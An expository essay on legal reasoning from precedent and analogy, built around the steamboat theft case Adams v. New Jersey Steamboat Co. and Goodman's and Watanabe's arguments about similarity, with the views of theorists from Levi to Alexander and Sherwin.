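# Competing analogies and the practice of distinguishing cases

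## Deciding a new case by an old one

Reasoning from cases means using the answer to an earlier question to settle a new one. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States do this most openly. Large parts of their law, including contract, civil wrongs and trusts, grew out of judges' decisions rather than statutes, so lawyers have to read old cases to learn what the law in these areas requires. Other institutions also follow their past decisions, though less formally, and people arguing about right and wrong often appeal to a case on which everyone agrees.

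### The parts of a judgment

Most lawsuits don't matter to later courts, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only the facts. When the parties dispute the law itself, the court's judgment can guide later cases. Grant Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, divides such a judgment into five parts. In his example, the facts are that a trustee (someone who holds property for the benefit of another person, the beneficiary) wrongly gives the property to a recipient who knows nothing of the wrong. The issue is whether the recipient may keep it. In its reasoning, the court weighs her good faith and the trustee's legal power to transfer the property against the fact that she paid nothing. The ruling is that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must give it back. The result is that the beneficiary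 wins.

A case is authority for a particular ruling, which lawyers call its ratio, short for *ratio decidendi*. The ratio consists of the facts that the court treated as sufficient for its result. Here, those facts were receipt of trust property, breach of trust, and no payment. The court also considered the recipient's good faith, but it did not change the result and is not part of the ratio. Other remarks in the judgment are not binding.

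Judges rarely label the ratio, and it can be hard to know how broadly to describe the facts in it. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a manufacturer could be liable to a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, even though the two had no contract. The ruling might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Lamond advises reading the judgment as a whole, since the court's reasoning usually supports one level of generality over the others, though sometimes it doesn't and the ruling stays vague.

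### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A precedent is a decided case that later decision-makers must follow or distinguish, even if they think it wrong. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer gives the example of a cook who boils an egg for six minutes, likes it, and boils the next one for six minutes. The cook has learned from the past but isn't obeying it, because he repeats the six minutes only because he thinks it is the right time. Similarly, a judge who is convinced by an opinion from another state isn't obeying precedent. Precedent makes a difference when the judge is not convinced. In 2002, Justice Anthony Kennedy of the US Supreme Court applied a ruling called *Apprendi* while stating that he still believed it wrong. He was following *stare decisis*, a court's obligation to follow its own earlier decisions. Lower courts have the plainer duty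 of following the courts above them.

A court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because the facts differ, even though the precedent's ratio covers the new case. The court does not call the precedent wrong. Suppose a second recipient of trust property also paid nothing for it, but has since used it as security for a loan. All three facts in the old ratio are present. The court may still let her keep the property on the ground that she relied on the gift to her detriment, as long as the first beneficiary would still have won the first case under the new, narrower ruling.

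Overruling deprives a precedent of its authority because the earlier court decided it wrongly. Fewer courts can overrule a precedent than can distinguish one. The English Court of Appeal could distinguish a House of Lords decision but never overrule it, and the Lords themselves maintained until 1966 that they could not overrule their own decisions, as Lamond records in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. A recent American example of overruling is *Trump v. Slaughter*. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court had upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. Over the years the Court declined to extend that ruling beyond its facts, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*, and in June 2026 it overruled what remained. "If anything more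 is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it," Chief Justice Roberts wrote, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The majority cited the quality of the old decision's reasoning, its fit with other cases, its workability and the interests of those who had relied on it. *A President Unbound*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, criticises the Court for giving *stare decisis* little if any weight.

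### Precedent and analogy

A legal analogy uses a decided case as a reason in a new case that it does not strictly cover. If the law lets people consent to a tattoo, a lawyer can argue that it should let them consent to a decorative branding. No court has to accept this argument. Analogies vary in strength. Tattooing is a close analogy for branding, while boxing is a more distant one for sadomasochistic injury, though boxing and sadomasochism both involve hurting someone who has agreed to it. Theorists disagree about whether an argument by analogy needs a general principle to connect the two cases or can rest on the particular reasons behind the old decision.

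Schauer (2008), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, argues that decision-makers experience precedent as a constraint, whereas they choose analogies because they find them helpful. He disagrees with psychologists who study analogy, who have often treated precedent as a very strong analogy. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and an opponent of the war could have compared him to Idi Amin, a brutal dictator on whom the United States never made war. A judge facing a binding precedent has no such choice, and the precedent may block the outcome she prefers.

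Lamond points to another asymmetry between extending a precedent and distinguishing it. A court may refuse to extend an old decision simply because it finds the rationale bad. The common law once held that a husband could not commit the offence of raping his wife, and when judges and lawyers came to see the rule as objectionable, nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. But a court without the power to overrule a precedent cannot distinguish it on grounds that imply it was wrong from the start.

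Capps (2026) notes in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* that lawyers constantly argue from precedents to cases outside their rulings, which would be odd if a precedent had authority only within its ruling. On his theory, a judge respects a precedent by supposing that its ruling is true and asking what else she would then believe. In his example, a trial judge doubts, before the Supreme Court decides *Bivens* (1971), that the Bill of Rights lets people sue federal officers directly. She assigns a probability of 0.10 to both the Fourth Amendment (on searches) and the Third (on quartering soldiers in homes) allowing such suits, 0.05 to only the Fourth allowing them, 0.05 to only the Third, and 0.80 to neither. Her probability that the Third Amendment allows suits is therefore 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. *Bivens* then holds that the Fourth Amendment does allow suits. She must rule out the last two possibilities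 and rescale the others, which raises her probability for the Third Amendment to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 0.67. She now allows a Third Amendment claim that she would have dismissed before, although *Bivens* had nothing to do with quartering soldiers.

If Capps is right, the difference between precedent and analogy is partly one of degree, because a ruling binds outright within its scope and shifts the odds outside it. How far it shifts them depends on the judge. A judge who started with 0.05 for both amendments and 0.10 for the Fourth alone would end at 0.33 and reject the quartering claim. Capps considers this a strength of the theory because it explains how judges with different outlooks can disagree in good faith about whether a precedent is distinguishable. It also means that judges can't simply look up how much weight a precedent carries beyond its own ruling.

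Moral reasoners have no courts and no *stare decisis*, yet they argue from cases all the time. Someone who is sure that it is wrong to read a friend's diary, but unsure about reading the messages on a friend's unlocked phone, can compare the two. Lamond lists three replies open to her. She can accept that the same reasons apply to both, find a difference that matters, or decide that she was wrong about the diary. A lower court does not have that last option. Her verdict on the diary counts only so far as it is correct, but settled cases are still useful to her because people are often surer of their verdicts on concrete cases than of any theory that would explain them.

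### Why courts follow decisions they think wrong

Lamond finds most of the standard justifications for following past decisions weaker than they look. Consistency is a good reason to stick with an earlier choice where the law allowed either answer, but not to repeat an error. If the first litigant got a windfall, the next has no claim to the same one. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, adds that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is nearly empty without a test of likeness. The argument from expectations is circular, since people are entitled to expect courts to follow past decisions only if the courts already have a practice of doing so, or some independent reason to. A stronger justification is that judges are fallible and disagree with one another. If each judge started afresh, nobody could predict the outcome of a dispute, whereas a shared stock of decisions lets people forecast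 what a court will do and plan around it. Schauer collects similar reasons in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. Justice Brandeis thought it more important in most matters to settle a question than to settle it correctly, and Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, warned that reopening every past decision in every case would increase the labour of judges to breaking point. These reasons support following some bad decisions, but not every bad decision for ever, so Lamond thinks courts also need the power to overrule.

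### The theft on the *Drew*

On the night of 17 June 1889, Harry Adams travelled from New York to Albany on the New Jersey Steamboat Company's boat, the *Drew*. He was going to St. Paul, Minnesota, and carried $160 for travel expenses. He had paid for a stateroom (a private cabin), and before going to bed he locked the door, fastened the windows and left the money in his clothes. During the night a thief took it, apparently by reaching in through the window. The jury found that Adams had not been careless and that the sum was reasonable to carry. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1896), Judge O'Brien said the single remaining question was whether the company had to pay without proof that it had been negligent.

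The court could draw on two bodies of law. The common law treated innkeepers as insurers of their guests' money and belongings, so an innkeeper was strictly liable for a theft, even if he had taken every care. Judges justified this rule on the grounds that guests had to trust innkeepers and that this trust tempted innkeepers to defraud and steal from them. If the same rule applied to a steamboat company, Adams would win.

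Railway sleeping cars came under a different rule. The leading New York case, *Carpenter v. New York, N.H. & H.R. Co.* (1891), concerned Philip Carpenter, who took a night train to Boston in July 1885 and slept in a berth with only curtains between him and the aisle. He put his vest under his pillow with $40 in it and woke to find the money gone. Chief Judge Follett ruled that proof of the loss was not enough and that the passenger had to give some evidence of negligence, a rule under which Adams would lose.

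Carpenter won, although the court's rule favored carriers. A single employee had served as conductor and porter while also blacking shoes for his own profit, and the railroad offered no evidence that anyone had kept watch. A strict reader could say that the negligence requirement did not affect the outcome, since Carpenter would also have won under the innkeepers' rule. O'Brien nevertheless treated the requirement as the court's holding.

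The Court of Appeals decided unanimously for Adams. O'Brien called the steamer "for all practical purposes, a floating inn" and said that *Carpenter* did not control the question because a traveller in an open berth does not expect the security of a locked stateroom.

Adams's case shows two difficulties in reasoning from decided cases. One is that several earlier cases may fit the new one and point to different answers. The *Drew* resembled an inn because it rented out private rooms for the night, and a sleeping car because it carried people who slept on the way. Earlier steamboat cases were closer matches, but they conflicted too. O'Brien cited two in which courts had held the carrier liable as an insurer, one of them against this same company. But in *The John Brooks* (1872), where a thief had robbed a stateroom, the federal District Court in Maine required only reasonable precautions of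 the steamboat's owners. The Maine decision did not bind a New York court, but it was about as close an analogy as one could ask for.

The other difficulty is that a court can nearly always find some difference between the new case and an old one. O'Brien relied on the locked door. The company could have replied that an old-time traveller had to stop at whatever inn he reached by nightfall, while Adams chose his boat and chose to pay for a cabin. Whether the court had to distinguish *Carpenter* at all depends on how one reads it. Follett wrote that "carriers" in general do not undertake to keep safe what passengers have not handed over to them. A steamboat company is a carrier, so on this broad reading the case covered Adams, and the court had to find a difference that mattered. But if *Carpenter* was only a decision about sleeping cars, it was just an analogy, which the court was free to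 reject.

Some judges have openly acknowledged the discretion this gives them. Ratio Juris' *Analogy & Metaphor* (2011), a blog post, quotes E. W. Thomas's summary of the English judge Lord Denning's views, according to which a judge can get around a wrong previous decision by finding some minor distinction that will "serve its turn". Other judges avoid choosing between the earlier cases. In *Arthur v. Pullman Co.*, a later case, a passenger lost baggage from a private stateroom on a sleeping car, which put him halfway between Carpenter and Adams. The porter had a key to the room, but the passenger did not. The judge found enough evidence of the company's negligence to decide the case on that ground, and said that he need not consider the earlier decisions.

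## Why likeness alone does not select a precedent

Judge O'Brien treated the steamboat *Drew* as more like an inn than a sleeping car. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that counting shared features can never show one pair of things to be more alike than another. If he is right, counting what the *Drew* had in common with each can't confirm O'Brien's comparison, and a court can't find the closest precedent by counting shared facts until somebody has decided which facts matter.

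### Goodman's argument

Goodman considers three definitions of likeness and rejects each. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything else, because any two things share some property. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. The third, more sensible-sounding definition is comparative, so that one pair is more alike than another if it has more properties in common. Goodman answers that every pair has the same number in common. He treats a property as a class of things (to be red is to belong to the class of red things) and allows any class, however odd. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes: the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a universe of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes.

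Goodman agrees that counting only the important properties, or adding up their importance, would produce a ranking, but he thinks importance varies "with every shift of context and interest". At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may sort the luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination and ownership, so each will pair up different bags. Similarly, if two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a red one, the two colourless glasses seem most alike until a thirsty person learns that one contains water, the other hydrochloric acid, and the red one water with a drop of vegetable dye.

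Naming the respect in which two things are alike removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "alike" redundant. To say that the *Drew* resembled an inn in having private rooms with locks is just to say that both had them.

The instruction to do what was done before has the same problem. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told to "do that again" can reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the gesture. Goodman makes the same point about prediction. A scientist who plots measurements that fall on a straight line expects the next one to fall on it too. But many other curves pass through the same points, and whatever the next measurement is, it will lie on some curve with the earlier ones. Goodman is therefore quite sure that the future will be like the past, but he can't tell in what way. Similarly, a judge who promises only to decide as earlier courts did can keep that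 promise whichever way he rules. The court that ruled for Adams followed the rule for inns, but it could have ruled against him by following the rule for sleeping cars.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe reached Goodman's result from ordinary descriptions joined by "and", "or" and "not", rather than from arbitrary classes. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans are. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the general proof, but a small example is enough to show how it works.

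Take places where a traveller might sleep, and record two facts about each: whether the sleeper can lock the door, and whether the place moves. There are four kinds of place:

- a steamboat stateroom, which locks and moves
- an inn room, which locks and stays put
- a sleeping-car berth, which doesn't lock but moves
- a dormitory on land, which neither locks nor moves.

A predicate is a description that is true or false of each kind. Two wordings that are true of exactly the same kinds count as one predicate. Since a predicate can be true or false of each of the four kinds independently, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. They include "locks", "locks and moves", "doesn't lock or doesn't move", and "locks or doesn't lock", which is true of all four kinds.

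A predicate that is true of both the stateroom and the inn room can be either true or false of each of the other two kinds, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such predicates. By the same reasoning, 4 predicates are true of the stateroom and false of the inn room, 4 are true of the inn room and false of the stateroom, and 4 are false of both. The two places therefore share 4 predicates and differ on 8. These numbers are the same for every pair, because the calculation does not depend on which two kinds are chosen.

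| Pair | The four predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Stateroom and inn room | locks; locks or moves; locks or stays put; locks or doesn't lock |
| Stateroom and berth | moves; locks or moves; moves or doesn't lock; locks or doesn't lock |
| Stateroom and dormitory | locks if and only if it moves; locks or stays put; moves or doesn't lock; locks or doesn't lock |

Even the dormitory, which differs from the stateroom on both recorded facts, ties with the inn room and the berth in its likeness to the stateroom. Recording more facts doesn't break the tie. Three yes-or-no facts give 8 kinds of place and 256 predicates. For any two kinds, 64 predicates are true of both and 128 are true of only one. In each of these examples, two places of different kinds share exactly a third of the predicates true of at least one of them. The only exceptions are places of the same kind, which match on every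 recorded fact, and a court that recorded every fact would never find two cases of the same kind.

Quine (1969) noticed that anyone who defines likeness by shared properties has to say what counts as a property, which is no easier than defining likeness. Most people will want to exclude "locks if and only if it moves" as a fake property. One way to do this, roughly David Armstrong's proposal, is to allow descriptions built with "and" but ban those built with "or" or "not". Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that this ban excludes far too much. Suppose the stateroom has two properties, locking and moving. Then "locks and moves" is a property too. But "locks" is true of exactly the same places as "locks, or locks and moves", so it is equivalent to an "or" description of two properties, and the ban excludes it. The rule can be kept only if nothing has more than one property, in which case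 no two different things have any in common.

Another response is to count just the two facts we began with. The stateroom shares one fact with the inn room, one with the berth and none with the dormitory, which at least puts the dormitory last. But we could have begun with different facts. We could call a place "matched" if it both locks and moves, or does neither, and record "locks" and "matched" instead of "locks" and "moves". We lose no information, because a place moves exactly when "locks" and "matched" are both true of it or both false. However, the stateroom and the dormitory are both matched, while the berth is neither matched nor lockable. The dormitory now ties with the inn room, and the berth comes last.

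"Matched" is a silly word that no lawyer would use, but the theorem doesn't explain why it is silly. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's puzzle about "grue" as cases of a relativity that comes from logic and language. "Grue" is an invented colour word that covers green things examined before a certain date and blue things otherwise.

### Adding weights

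Counting some predicates for more than others breaks the tie. Blumson's *Pictures and Properties* proposes dividing the total weight of the properties two things share by the total weight of the properties that at least one of them has. Suppose "locks" has a weight of 3, "moves" has a weight of 1, and everything else has a weight of zero. The stateroom and the inn room share "locks", so they resemble each other to degree 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The stateroom and the berth share only "moves", so they score 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. Swapping the weights swaps the scores, and with equal weights both pairs score 0.5. O'Brien, who relied on the locked door, decided as if the lock weighed more. Chief Judge Follett's broad remark about "carriers" in *Carpenter* gives the weight to moving.

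The ranking therefore depends entirely on the weights, and Watanabe's proof doesn't determine what they are. Blumson leaves it open whether they measure importance to somebody, as Goodman thought, or an objective "naturalness", as the philosopher David Lewis did. Lewis looked to fundamental physics for the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Blumson points out that everyday objects don't usually resemble one another in these respects. Such properties would be even less useful for deciding who pays for a theft on a steamboat.

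Blumson thinks logic places some limits on the weights. If one description entails another, the more specific one should weigh at least as much. "Ginger beer" should weigh at least as much as "drink", since all ginger beer is drink. This fits Lamond's point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an analogy is stronger the more specific the shared description is, because a specific description leaves less room to distinguish the cases. But this limit doesn't determine how much more the specific description should weigh, and it doesn't apply to locks and movement, since neither entails the other.

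### How broadly to describe the snail case

Lawyers meet this problem when they decide how broadly to read a case such as *Donoghue v Stevenson*. Lamond cites the legal theorist Julius Stone for the rival descriptions of the bottle containing the snail. All of them are true, and none is more accurate than the others.

A case about ginger beer can be described at several levels of generality, and each description brings in a different set of later cases as "the same". "Ginger beer" covers the next bottle of ginger beer. "Drink" adds lemonade, and "consumable" adds a tin of bad meat. "Article for human use" would add a shirt that gives its wearer a rash, and "anything that can injure if carelessly made" might add a roof tile that falls on a passer-by. The shirt and the ginger beer are the same at one level and different at the level below, and comparing them more closely won't show which level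 to use.

The possibility of inspection, which is not on the ladder from ginger beer to dangerous things, separated two later English cases described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift collapsed after an engineering firm had repaired it negligently, and the court extended the principle of *Donoghue* to make the firm liable. In *Farr v Butters* (1932), a defective crane injured a workman, and the court did not apply the principle, although a lift and a crane are surely more like each other as objects than either is like a bottle of ginger beer. The workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects, whereas the drinker in *Donoghue* could not see inside the opaque bottle.

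A run of decisions narrows the choice. Once a court has applied *Donoghue* to a lift, nobody can maintain that its principle covers only drinks. But several descriptions will usually still fit all the decided cases and give different results in the next one, just as several curves can fit the same measurements. There may also be no single feature that all the cases share, even if each resembles every other in some respect. Goodman imagines three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour is on all three.

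### What judges bring to the comparison

A judge can fairly reply that nobody comes to a case in Watanabe's position, with 16 predicates and no idea which of them matter. Goodman himself says that similarity is clear enough in ordinary talk, where context and circumstance confine it. The passenger at the airport can easily tell which bag is relevantly like the one she lost.

The legal question partly determines which likenesses matter to a judge. Lamond gives the example of knives, which are analogous to guns if the question is about weapons and to teaspoons if it is about cutlery. Likewise, duress is analogous to provocation when the question concerns defences to a crime, and to incitement when it concerns complicity in one. The purpose of a rule also matters. The innkeepers' rule rested on trust, so a court asked to extend it would look for facts about trust. Finally, years of training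 and practice teach lawyers which facts are relevant. A lawyer reading *Carpenter* would have noticed at once that the berth had only curtains, and would not have asked the colour of the vest that held the stolen money. Lamond says the forecasts that precedent makes possible draw on the legal materials, the accepted ways of reasoning and the general culture the judges come from. Such forecasts would fail far more often if judges differed in how they weighed likenesses as freely as Goodman's remarks about importance might suggest.

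This seems right, so the theorem doesn't prove that judges compare cases arbitrarily. But judges with a common training don't necessarily give similarities the same weights. *The John Brooks* and Adams's case both involved a thief and a stateroom, and the courts disagreed. Nor has anyone stated the weights in general form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogical reasoning, nobody has formulated an acceptable set of rules for valid analogical inference, and there is no plausible candidate.

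Anyone who gives this reply also concedes Goodman's main point, because they are relying on training, purpose and practice to select the precedent. A judge who calls one precedent closer has already weighed the similarities and differences. Theorists disagree about whether the weights must come from a general principle, and a computer program that ranks precedents also needs a source for them. To answer O'Brien, the steamboat company would have had to argue that a lock on the door is no reason to make a carrier pay for a theft it took care to prevent. Listing more ways in which the *Drew* resembled a train would not have answered him.

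## Whether an analogy needs a principle behind it

When Judge O'Brien compared the *Drew* to an inn, he gave the locked stateroom more weight than the fact that the boat moved. Several theorists think that only a general principle can justify a choice like this. In Adams's case, the principle might be that anyone who rents a traveller a private room for the night is liable for thefts from it. Such a principle, called a warranting principle, makes a shared feature (here, the private room) relevant to the outcome in both cases. Other theorists think a trained judge can see which features matter without such a principle.

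Whether O'Brien relied on a principle matters to the losing side, because the steamboat company could argue that a principle was wrong or had an exception. If he simply thought the boat was like an inn, the company could only reply that it didn't see the likeness.

### Levi: rules that change as judges use them

Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor and later US Attorney General, gave a classic account of legal reasoning in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948). In his account, a judge sees a likeness between an earlier case and the new one, states the rule she takes the earlier case to contain, and then applies that rule to the new case. The rule is not fixed before the comparison, and the next judge may restate it.

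One of his examples is a line of American cases on dangerous products. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a dealer in medicines had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. New York's highest court held him liable to a woman who fell ill, although she had bought the medicine from someone else, because a mislabelled poison puts life in imminent danger. Lawyers then had to work out which other products belonged in the same category. The court excluded a flywheel in 1870 and a steam boiler in 1873, but included a scaffold in 1882 and a coffee urn in 1909, though it's hard to believe that a coffee urn is more dangerous than a steam boiler. In 1916 Cardozo added a car with a defective wheel, and by then the category covered anything likely to endanger people if carelessly made. Nobody could have derived that rule from the poison case in 1852.

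On Levi's account, O'Brien changed a rule in the same way. By treating the *Drew* as an inn, the court turned a rule about innkeepers into one about businesses that provide travellers with what O'Brien called "rooms and entertainment". The innkeepers' rule had been held not to cover sleeping cars a few years earlier.

Levi's account is convincing as a history of how legal categories grow. It is less helpful on justification, because the judge sees the likeness before she has stated any rule. Levi was aware of this. He thought finding the similarity was the key step and the hard question was when it is just to treat different cases as if they were the same, but he didn't offer a test for answering it.

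### Sunstein: principles that stay near the ground

Cass Sunstein, in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), makes the principle part of an argument by analogy. On his account, a judge notes which features a decided case and a new case share and which they don't. By thinking about the two together, she finds or creates a principle that explains how the law treats the decided case, and she applies it to the new case if it covers that case too. In one of his examples, an employer may not fire someone for serving on a jury, and lawyers infer that an employer may not fire someone for refusing to commit perjury. The connecting principle might be that employers can't punish people for doing their legal duty.

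Such a principle can be modest. It doesn't explain why legal duties matter more than an employer's freedom to choose his staff, and Sunstein thinks judges usually shouldn't try to explain that. He developed this idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People make an incompletely theorized agreement when they agree on a result, or on a fairly specific principle, while disagreeing or having no view about the deeper reasons for it. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species for the sake of nature itself, for the stability of ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

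The judges in Adams's case could have agreed in this way. One might have thought strict liability would make steamboat companies hire honest crews, another that the company could spread the cost of thefts over everyone's fares, and a third that safety was part of what Adams had paid for. All three could accept that a carrier who rents out private rooms has the same duty as an innkeeper. O'Brien based the innkeepers' rule on public policy, because guests have to trust innkeepers, and he found no good reason to relax it for a boat. The case report records only that the other judges concurred, so they may have had their own reasons.

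Sunstein therefore agrees that an analogy needs a principle but denies that it needs a deep one. Ronald Dworkin objected that analogy without theory is blind, because a shallow principle needs defending once someone proposes another that fits the same cases.

### Brewer: guess a rule, test it, apply it

*Exemplary Reasoning* (Brewer 1996) describes more exactly where the principle enters the reasoning. A judge who is unsure about a new case first guesses a rule that would explain the decided ones. This step, called abduction, isn't logically valid, because other rules might explain the same decisions. She then tests whether the rule entails the result in each case it covers, and whether it sorts the cases in a way that some further rationale explains and justifies. If it passes both tests, she applies it to the new case by deduction. Brewer calls the rule an "analogy-warranting rule", which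 is a warranting principle in strict form.

He uses *Mills v. Wyman*, an old Massachusetts case, to show how a judge can revise such a rule. A stranger had looked after a dying young man at his own expense, and the man's father afterwards promised to repay him, then changed his mind. At common law a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something for it, and help already given doesn't count. But some earlier judges had said that a moral obligation to pay was enough. Chief Judge Parker agreed that the father had a moral obligation, but noticed that in the earlier cases the person making the promise had once owed an enforceable debt, which bankruptcy or some other legal rule had wiped out. The father had never owed such a debt. Parker concluded that the earlier judges had spoken too broadly and that a moral obligation was enough only when it came with an old, extinguished debt,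 so the stranger lost.

We can treat the steamboat case the same way. The decisions to explain are the innkeeper cases, *Carpenter*, and the two earlier steamboat cases that O'Brien relied on, *Crozier* and *Macklin*. Here are five guesses.

| Guess | Innkeepers | *Carpenter* | *Crozier* and *Macklin* | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who carries passengers overnight insures the money they keep with them | no conflict | conflict | fits | wins |
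| Only someone who lodges travellers on land insures the money they keep with them | fits | fits | conflict | loses |
| A carrier insures only what passengers hand over to it | no conflict | fits | conflict | loses |
| Anyone who rents a traveller a private room for the night insures the money in it | fits | no conflict | fits | wins |
| Anyone who provides for all of a traveller's needs overnight, including a private room, insures the money in it | fits | no conflict | fits | wins |

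*Carpenter* rules out the first guess. The second and third fail only because of the earlier steamboat cases. In another steamboat case, *Dunn v. New Haven Steam Boat Co*, a passenger also lost his property, but the court saw no parallel between an innkeeper and a carrier. It said that a carrier owes only ordinary care for things the passenger keeps in his own charge, which is close to the third guess. O'Brien had a reason to prefer *Macklin*, because his own court had affirmed the judgment in that case, apparently without publishing a report.

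The fourth and fifth guesses both remain possible, and both let Adams recover his money, but they can give different results in other cases. The passenger in *Arthur v. Pullman* lost baggage from a private room on a sleeping car. Under the fourth guess, the Pullman company is an insurer because it rented him the room. Under the fifth, it probably isn't, since the railroad did the carrying. O'Brien's opinion supports both guesses. He relied on the locked room, but he also said that a sleeping car is only an "adjunct" to the railroad's contract with the passenger, whereas a steamboat company takes entire charge of the traveller.

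Brewer's demand for a rationale helps only partly here. The trust that guests have to place in innkeepers explains why a steamboat with staterooms should count as an inn, but not why a sleeping car shouldn't. A man asleep behind a curtain, with a porter walking past, has to trust the staff at least as much as a man behind a locked door does. To exclude sleeping cars, O'Brien switched to another rationale, that a passenger in an open berth doesn't expect the same security. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't follow from the original reason for the innkeepers' rule.

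O'Brien also compared the money to baggage, without relying on inns. If Adams had packed the $160 in his trunk, the company would have had to replace it as lost baggage, unless an act of God or a public enemy caused the loss. O'Brien could not easily see why money in Adams's clothes should be less protected. This argument would have worked for Carpenter too, since railroads were also liable for baggage, so it needs an extra condition, as the rule about moral obligation did in *Mills*. The condition available to the court in *Dunn* was that a passenger hands over a trunk but keeps his clothes.

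So Brewer's procedure makes the court's choices visible, which is a real advantage over Levi's. It doesn't make them for the court.

### Weinreb: seeing the likeness first

*Legal Reason* (2005), by the Harvard law professor Lloyd Weinreb, rejects the idea that analogy needs a rule to support it. Weinreb describes analogy as solving a problem by looking to a similar problem and its solution, and thinks lawyers do this as everybody else does. He argues that it is a valid form of reasoning and depends on an innate human ability to recognise the general in the particular. In his preface, he complains that even Levi, who approved of analogy, considered it rationally "flawed", and asks how flawed reasoning could have the good effects Levi credits it with.

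In Adams's case, the first he discusses in detail, he says O'Brien knew what inns are for, how people travel by steamboat and how the law had treated both. With that knowledge, O'Brien could see that a passenger who pays for a room and goes to bed in it is in the position of a guest at an inn. He didn't need to work out a rule about private rooms first. Similarly, a man who once freed a stuck window by rubbing it with a candle doesn't need a theory of friction before he tries the same thing on the runners of a sticking drawer.

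This is probably a fair description of how the comparison occurs to people. But the man finds out if he picked the wrong comparison, because the candle doesn't work and the drawer still sticks. A judge who picks the wrong precedent gets no such sign, since the order looks the same as a correct one whether or not Adams gets his money.

Trained judges also do not always see the same likeness. O'Brien said the relations of steamboat company and passenger "differ in no essential respect" from those of innkeeper and guest, while the judges in *Dunn* could find no parallel. Both courts knew the same law and the same sort of boats. If Weinreb says that one court saw better than the other, he needs some way to tell which, and any answer would have to identify the features the other court missed and explain why they matter.

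*Analogy Expertise and Experience*, by Frederick Schauer and the psychologist Barbara Spellman, takes a position in between. They agree that a perception of similarity comes first, but they think it depends on the reasoner's knowledge, experience and training, so a lawyer sees likenesses in terms of legal categories she has learned. This explains the agreement among lawyers better than an innate ability that everyone has would. It also means that a lawyer's training includes some of the general rules, which she may use without being able to state them.

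### The case against analogy

In *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008), Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin deny that analogy is a distinct kind of reasoning. They think judges reason as everyone does, by deducing results from rules or by thinking openly about what would be best.

1. Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others.
2. So a likeness justifies treating two cases in the same way only if it is relevant to the outcome.
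3. Only a general principle can make a likeness relevant.
4. If the judge has such a principle, the principle decides the new case and the old case adds nothing.
5. If she doesn't have one, she is following an intuition, and that isn't reasoning.

It follows that an argument by analogy is either an application of a principle or no argument.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, reached a similar conclusion in his 2006 review of Weinreb's book, where he called analogy in judicial opinions a "surface phenomenon" (quoted in the blog post *Analogies*, 2006). Elsewhere he called it "no kind of reasoning at all", a remark Larson discusses in *Law's Enterprise*. Posner thought a judge should ask what policy lay behind the old rule and whether that policy applies to the new facts. O'Brien did say that "the same considerations of public policy apply to both relations". If that is true, it seems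 to be enough to support the decision without the phrase about a floating inn.

Goodman's and Watanabe's arguments make the first two premises hard to deny, and none of the theorists above needs to deny them. The other three premises are more doubtful.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Premise 3 some support. Suppose the courts have decided that a man who gets a woman's consent to sex by impersonating her husband is guilty of rape. Whether the same holds if he impersonates her boyfriend depends on the reason for that decision, and comparing the facts more carefully won't settle it. If the reason is that people share physical intimacy with a particular person, the same holds. If the reason is that the deception turned what she thought was marital sex into adultery, it doesn't, however similar the two deceptions are.

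But Lamond, who wrote the entry, points out that a reason need not be a single principle, since several considerations may support a decision together. English law reduces murder to manslaughter if the victim provoked the killer. One can argue that it should do the same for someone who kills because another person threatened him, since both defences allow for human weakness. However, the provoked killer has lost his self-control and his victim had a part in what happened, while someone under threat decides to kill a person who may have done nothing. These differences weaken the analogy without destroying it. A theory based on principles has difficulty explaining why lawyers talk of close and remote analogies, because a principle either covers a new case or it doesn't.

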